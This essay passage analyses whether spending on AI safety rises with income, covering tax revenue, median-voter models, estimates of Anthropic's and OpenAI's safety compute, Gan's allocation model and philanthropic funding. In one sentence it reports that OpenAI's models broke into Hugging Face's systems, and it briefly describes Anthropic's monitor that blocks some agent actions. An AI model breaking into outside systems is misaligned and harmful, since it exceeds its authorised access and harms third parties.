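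Leigh grants that growth has usually made life safer by paying for things like sanitation and better hospitals. But most of the obstacles he lists would remain if incomes doubled. Unborn people still couldn't vote, and foreigners would still get most of the benefit. Richer companies might also invest more in capability, which would require more safety work.

### How growth from AI would reach a public budget

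Government revenue doesn't automatically rise with national income. Most governments tax wages more heavily than capital income, such as profits and rent, and AI could shift income from wages to capital by doing work that people now do.

Suppose average income is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. The government taxes wages at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, so it collects 21 + 8 = 29. AI then doubles average income to 200, but wages rise by only 10 percent, to 66, while capital income rises to 134.

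| | Before | After | After, if capital tax yields only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 21 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Tax from capital income | 8 | 26.8 | 13.4 |
| Total revenue | 29 | 49.9 | 36.5 |
| Revenue as a share of GDP | 29% | 25% | 18% |
| Share of revenue needed to spend 1% of GDP on safety | 3.4% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Revenue rises by 72 percent, which is less than GDP grows, so a safety budget that takes a fixed share of revenue would shrink as a share of GDP. The last column shows what happens if owners avoid half of the tax on capital income, for example by moving profits abroad, which is easier than moving a job. This is a particular problem for Britain because American companies make most of the leading models, so some of the profit from AI used in Britain is income in the United States.

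In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that taxes on consumption could become the main source of government revenue if AI displaces human labour. A sales tax raises money whether the buyer's income comes from wages or shares. They warn that even these taxes would not raise enough if autonomous AI systems produced most output and used a growing share of it themselves, because people would then consume only a small part of what the economy makes. Governments might then have to tax the AI systems directly, at a rate low enough for the systems to keep growing.

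Faster growth could also raise the government's borrowing costs. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which pushes up interest rates. With £3 trillion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost Britain £30 billion a year, as much as Jones's benchmark for safety spending. Over time, growth would shrink the debt relative to GDP, but the government could face higher interest bills before it collects much of the extra revenue.

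### When GDP doubles and the median voter gains 10 percent

A government with plenty of revenue still has to want to spend it on safety. Economists often predict public spending from the preferences of the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by how much spending they want. In a majority vote on a single budget, this voter's preferred amount beats any alternative.

In the example above, suppose the median voter lives entirely on wages, which rise from 50 to 55 while average income rises from 100 to 200. Society initially spends 1 per person on safety, or 1 percent of GDP, which is the amount the median voter wants. The voter's income rises by only 10 percent. On its own, this increases the desired amount by roughly 5 percent if the income elasticity is 0.5, 10 percent if it is 1, and 21 percent if it is 2.

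The median voter's share of the bill has also fallen. If everyone pays the same tax rate on all income, raising an extra 1 per person used to cost this voter 50/100 = 0.50. It now costs 55/200 = 0.275, which is 45 percent cheaper, because the owners of capital pay most of the rest. The table is based on the assumption that halving the voter's cost would double the amount of safety spending the voter wants.

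| Safety spending as a share of GDP after GDP doubles | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income doubles | 0.71% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| Median income rises 10%, everyone pays the same amount | 0.52% | 0.55% | 0.61% |
| Median income rises 10%, wages taxed at 35% and capital at 20% | 0.82% | 0.86% | 0.95% |
| Median income rises 10%, same tax rate on all income | 0.95% | 1.00% | 1.10% |

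The safety share depends heavily on the income elasticity when everyone's income doubles, but hardly at all when the median voter gains only 10 percent. In that case, whether the share holds up or falls by almost half depends mostly on the tax system, and even an elasticity of 2 barely raises it in the most favourable case. Studies of how willingness to pay rises with income would therefore be a poor guide to public spending in an economy where most of the gains go to a few people.

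The weakest assumption in this example is that the voter responds to a lower price. Few people know how much of a public programme they pay for, and if they ignore it, every case with a 10 percent raise gives the low shares in the second row. Owners of capital would also have more money to lobby against taxes, and elections always involve issues other than AI safety budgets.

Safety spending would also have to compete with demands for cash. A voter whose pay has risen by 10 percent while the economy doubled may well think income support is more urgent. A payment of 5 to everyone would raise the median voter's income by about another 10 percent, and voters would see the money in their bank accounts. It would cost two and a half times as much as spending 1 percent of the new GDP on safety.

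## What AI developers and donors spend on safety

AI developers receive the income from AI before any government can tax it. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, so if the company treated safety as a luxury good, safety would take a growing share of a fast-growing budget. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a yearly safety budget, so outsiders can't check this directly, but Anthropic released enough figures in 2026 for a rough estimate.

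### Revenue from 2024 to 2026

The best figures come from the S-1 (the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public) that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. At the start of that year, the company had put its run-rate revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) at about $1 billion. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic had not yet filed.

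OpenAI's figures are less official, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) treats them as reported rather than filed. Press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion. An audited statement for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

### Safety's share of Anthropic's computing power

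Computing power, or compute, is Anthropic's largest expense, but the company's accounts don't show separately how much of it goes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's S-1, which states that the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload."

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The figure is conservative because, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carries out itself,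 while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute.

Gan calculates from the S-1 that at least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to something other than serving paying customers. The table uses these minimums as a stand-in for research compute and assumes that 6 percent of it went to safety in both periods.

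| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute spending | $7.3 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute not serving paying customers | $4.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Safety compute at 6 percent | $0.27 billion | $0.39 billion |
| Safety compute as a share of revenue | 5.9% | 2.4% |

On these assumptions, yearly spending on safety compute nearly tripled, but its share of revenue fell by more than half. The income elasticity is a little over 0.5. Revenue grew much faster than compute spending, so any fixed share of compute shrank relative to revenue. Safety compute would have kept pace with revenue only if its share of research compute had risen from about 2.4 percent in 2025 to 6 percent. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for 2025, so this can't be ruled out.

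The estimate is rough for other reasons too. One week in July may not be typical, and the third row includes compute used by free users and by Anthropic internally. The table also leaves out salaries. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. If a tenth of them worked on safety at a cost of $1 million each per year, they would add $530 million a year.

Research spending may also be a better yardstick than revenue, because research on new capabilities creates new dangers to study, while extra customers don't make a model much harder to test. If safety's share of research compute stayed at 6 percent, safety compute would have grown as fast as the total. Anthropic warns investors that its models may improve faster than its safety work, partly because AI now speeds up its research, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and co-authors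 argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent.

Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly 170 times the estimated yearly cost of its safety compute. Chips are scarcer than money, because customers have historically wanted more compute than Anthropic could supply. Chips running safety experiments can't also serve paying customers or train the next model.

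Outside investors will have little influence over how much Anthropic spends on safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes a share structure that gives ordinary shareholders no say in running the company.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company acquired more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units in 2023 and its total tripled every year, it would have 900 units after two years, and the promised 20 would be about 2 percent of the total.

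OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even the fixed amount. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the project, left in May 2024, and the company broke up their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and never came close to providing 20 percent.

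Some of the team's researchers continued similar work elsewhere in the company, so spending on alignment didn't fall to zero. But the pledge failed while OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly. Growth gave the company more compute, but also more profitable uses for it.

### Pauses that no safety budget includes

Developers also give up income for safety by training or releasing models later than they could. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to the S-1. It also limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations at first because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according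 to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

Such delays can cost more than a regular safety programme. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $860 million every two weeks. If a pause left a tenth of that compute idle for two weeks, the company would waste $86 million. Its safety compute for those two weeks would cost about $37 million by the estimate above. In practice a developer would probably use the idle chips for something else, and the main drawback would be a later product release.

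Moving staff to safety work is just as hard to see in a company's accounts. If a company takes 200 engineers off new products for three months to repair its security, and each costs $1 million a year, it has spent $50 million on safety without changing its payroll.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of the safety share would include all of these sacrifices, because it covers lost output as well as direct spending. Compute figures therefore understate the share at both companies in 2026. But the companies made these sacrifices in response to incidents and dangerous capabilities, not higher revenue. Anthropic also seems unwilling to slow down on its own. thezvi concludes from the S-1 that the company will wait for an industry-wide arrangement, and that it downplays to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety.

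### Whether customers or research should pay

Gan models where extra compute for safety research should come from. The model covers one developer during the 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. The developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, without cutting customers' service beyond a set limit or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months.

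If the compute for safety work comes from customers' share, new models arrive on schedule but people can use AI less in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service and safety researchers get more time before each dangerous stage. But the developer also spends longer at each stage and finishes the system later. In the main case, each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays completion by about three days.

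The best source of compute for extra safety work depends on what customers gain when the takeoff ends and the developer no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use all of the freed compute, their share jumps to 95 percent. They then lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they can't use any of it, they lose little by waiting, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too. The switch to using both sources happens when customers' share after the takeoff falls below 63.5 percent.

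For example, suppose the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the takeoff. At constant shares, that allows safety to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. These figures come from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs, including the three starting shares.

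Gan applies the model to Anthropic's accounts and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. A developer that already uses more than 64 percent of its compute for research loses little speed by moving a bit of that compute to safety, and at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent, which weakens the conclusion. The model also leaves out competition, except through the 12-month limit on delay.

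### Why the safety share falls in this model

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the safety share rises as society gets richer. In Gan's model, the developer should spend heavily on safety at first and then reduce its share relative to the customers' share. With the same 11.5 percent loss of services, the best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers this to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule gives the scenario a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 58 percent for a constant share.

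Early research is more useful because it protects against all the danger that follows. It is also cheaper for customers, since the developer has less compute and weaker models at that point. When the developer can freely adjust both shares, the best path satisfies:

growth of (safety share ÷ customer share) = 2 × growth of safety productivity + 2 × discount rate − growth of compute − growth of model quality − 2 × (current danger ÷ danger still ahead)

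Compute grows by about 11.6 percent a month in the scenario, and twice the discount rate is only 0.5 percent. So if safety researchers don't become more productive, the ratio falls by more than 10 percent a month, even before counting the last two terms.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The regulator gives lost services the same weight at every date. In the growth models, richer people value extra consumption less, which shifts resources towards safety.
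- Danger ends when the takeoff ends, so there is less and less left to protect against.
- What safety researchers learn depends on their share of compute, not the amount. Five percent of a huge computing system teaches them no more than 5 percent of a small one.

The first assumption matters most for whether safety is a luxury, because dropping it could reverse the result. If danger continues after the takeoff, the safety share still falls relative to customers, but more slowly. If more compute did help safety research, growth in compute might no longer push the ratio down, but better models and shrinking danger still would.

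The amount of safety work also falls only a little as its share shrinks, because total compute grows. By the model's equations, capability is halfway to its endpoint at about month 15, when the developer has nearly six times as much compute as at the start. Five percent of that equals 29 percent of the original compute, not far below the third or more that safety received at first.

Eighteen months is also too short for rising incomes to change people's priorities much. A developer that waited for higher revenue before funding safety would spend too late under Gan's schedule.

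### How much donors give

Donors can fund safety work that no developer wants to pay for, but their budgets have been small. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in an overview of the field that Coefficient Giving gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Rough estimates put all philanthropic funding for AI safety at around $100 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's safety compute alone would cost almost eight times as much, according to the estimate above.

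Much larger sums could follow. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, and that stake was then worth about $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience," which covers protection against risks from AI, but didn't say when it would spend the money or how it would divide it between the two. If 1 percent of the $25 billion went to AI safety, that would be $250 million, or two and a half years of philanthropic funding at the earlier rate.

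Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company has promised to match these gifts. The pledges are for charity in general, so AI safety will have to compete with causes like global health.

Companies' own commitments can be equally broad. Anthropic's IPO filing includes $200 million for studying how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This research may be valuable, but it won't make a model easier to control.

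### Gifts that rise and fall with AI shares

The value of a pledge of shares rises with the share price, even if the donor is no more generous. The table shows what a gift of 1 percent of Anthropic would have been worth at different dates, ignoring changes in the number of shares.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Value of a 1 percent gift |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
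| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.8 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.8 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $9.7 billion |
| October 2026, investors' earlier estimate | about $2 trillion | $20 billion |
| October 2026, a week later | about $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |

The gift rises in proportion to the company's value, an elasticity of 1, but giving could still rise quickly as a share of national income. If national income doubled while the price of AI stock rose tenfold, the same pledge would be worth five times as much relative to national income. This could happen without any donor seeing safety as a luxury, because growth would have made people who already wanted to give much richer than everyone else.

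The same link makes funding unreliable. The gift's value falls by $5 billion in the week between the last two rows, which equals 50 years of philanthropic funding at $100 million a year. AI safety groups have already been through one such collapse. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022, and a fund financed by FTX's founders became a major donor to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and many groups lost money they were counting on.

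A serious AI accident could cause another collapse by lowering the price of AI shares just when safety groups most need money. Governments tend to spend more after accidents, so public funding would usefully complement gifts of shares.

### Whether donors can stay independent

Donors often have money in the companies whose products they want to make safer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in it. Such investments can affect research even if neither donor interferes. Suppose a nonprofit holds $100 million in Anthropic shares and is about to publish a report that could lower the share price by 5 percent. Publishing could cost the nonprofit $5 million, perhaps as much as it spends on research in a year.

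A charity can largely solve that problem by selling its shares and buying a broad range of investments, so that it no longer depends on one developer's success. Selling will be much easier once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange. But a charity that sells gives up the chance of a much larger endowment if AI keeps growing, so charities that care most about future AI risk may be tempted to keep their shares.

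Even after a sale, a research group may hesitate to criticise the company whose staff it hopes will donate again. Pledges also give Anthropic's employees influence inside the company. According to thezvi's description of the S-1, employees receive special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and together with the founders they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Shares held by the company's Public Benefit Fund carry no votes until the fund sells them.

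Donor funding gives safety researchers more independence than a developer's own safety budget, because a developer can reassign its researchers at any time, as OpenAI did in 2024. If a donor withdraws, a charity with several years of reserves has time to find another.

### Work that serves both safety and the product

All these totals depend on what counts as safety. Developers often train models by having people rate the models' answers, a technique that began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Making a model follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents, and customers will also pay for it.

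Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go mainly to safety, 10 serve safety and capability equally, and 84 go to capability. Under Anthropic's rule, safety's share is 6 percent. Counting half of the shared work would raise it to 11 percent, and counting all of it to 16 percent. A change in definition alone could make safety effort appear to nearly triple.

Some safety work is routine monitoring rather than research. Anthropic screens every action by the AI agents on its main research platform, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. The company also runs classifiers that check customers' conversations for dangerous requests. Its researchers report that an early version raised the cost of running a model by about 24 percent and a later one by about 1 percent. Measured by spending, that improvement looks like a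 large cut in safety, although customers and the public lost no protection.

In Gan's model, a regulator gains more from learning whether safety work also speeds up capability than from learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive. If the work does speed up capability, it delays progress less and costs customers less, so the regulator can require more of it.

A legal minimum for safety compute would give developers a reason to count other work as safety research. A company that uses 5 percent of its compute for safety could meet a 15 percent requirement by relabelling its work on product reliability. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share for "transparent" safety research, which outsiders could examine. If transparency means publishing the results, the rule would make mislabelled work easier to spot, but it could also discourage research on weaknesses that attackers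 might exploit.
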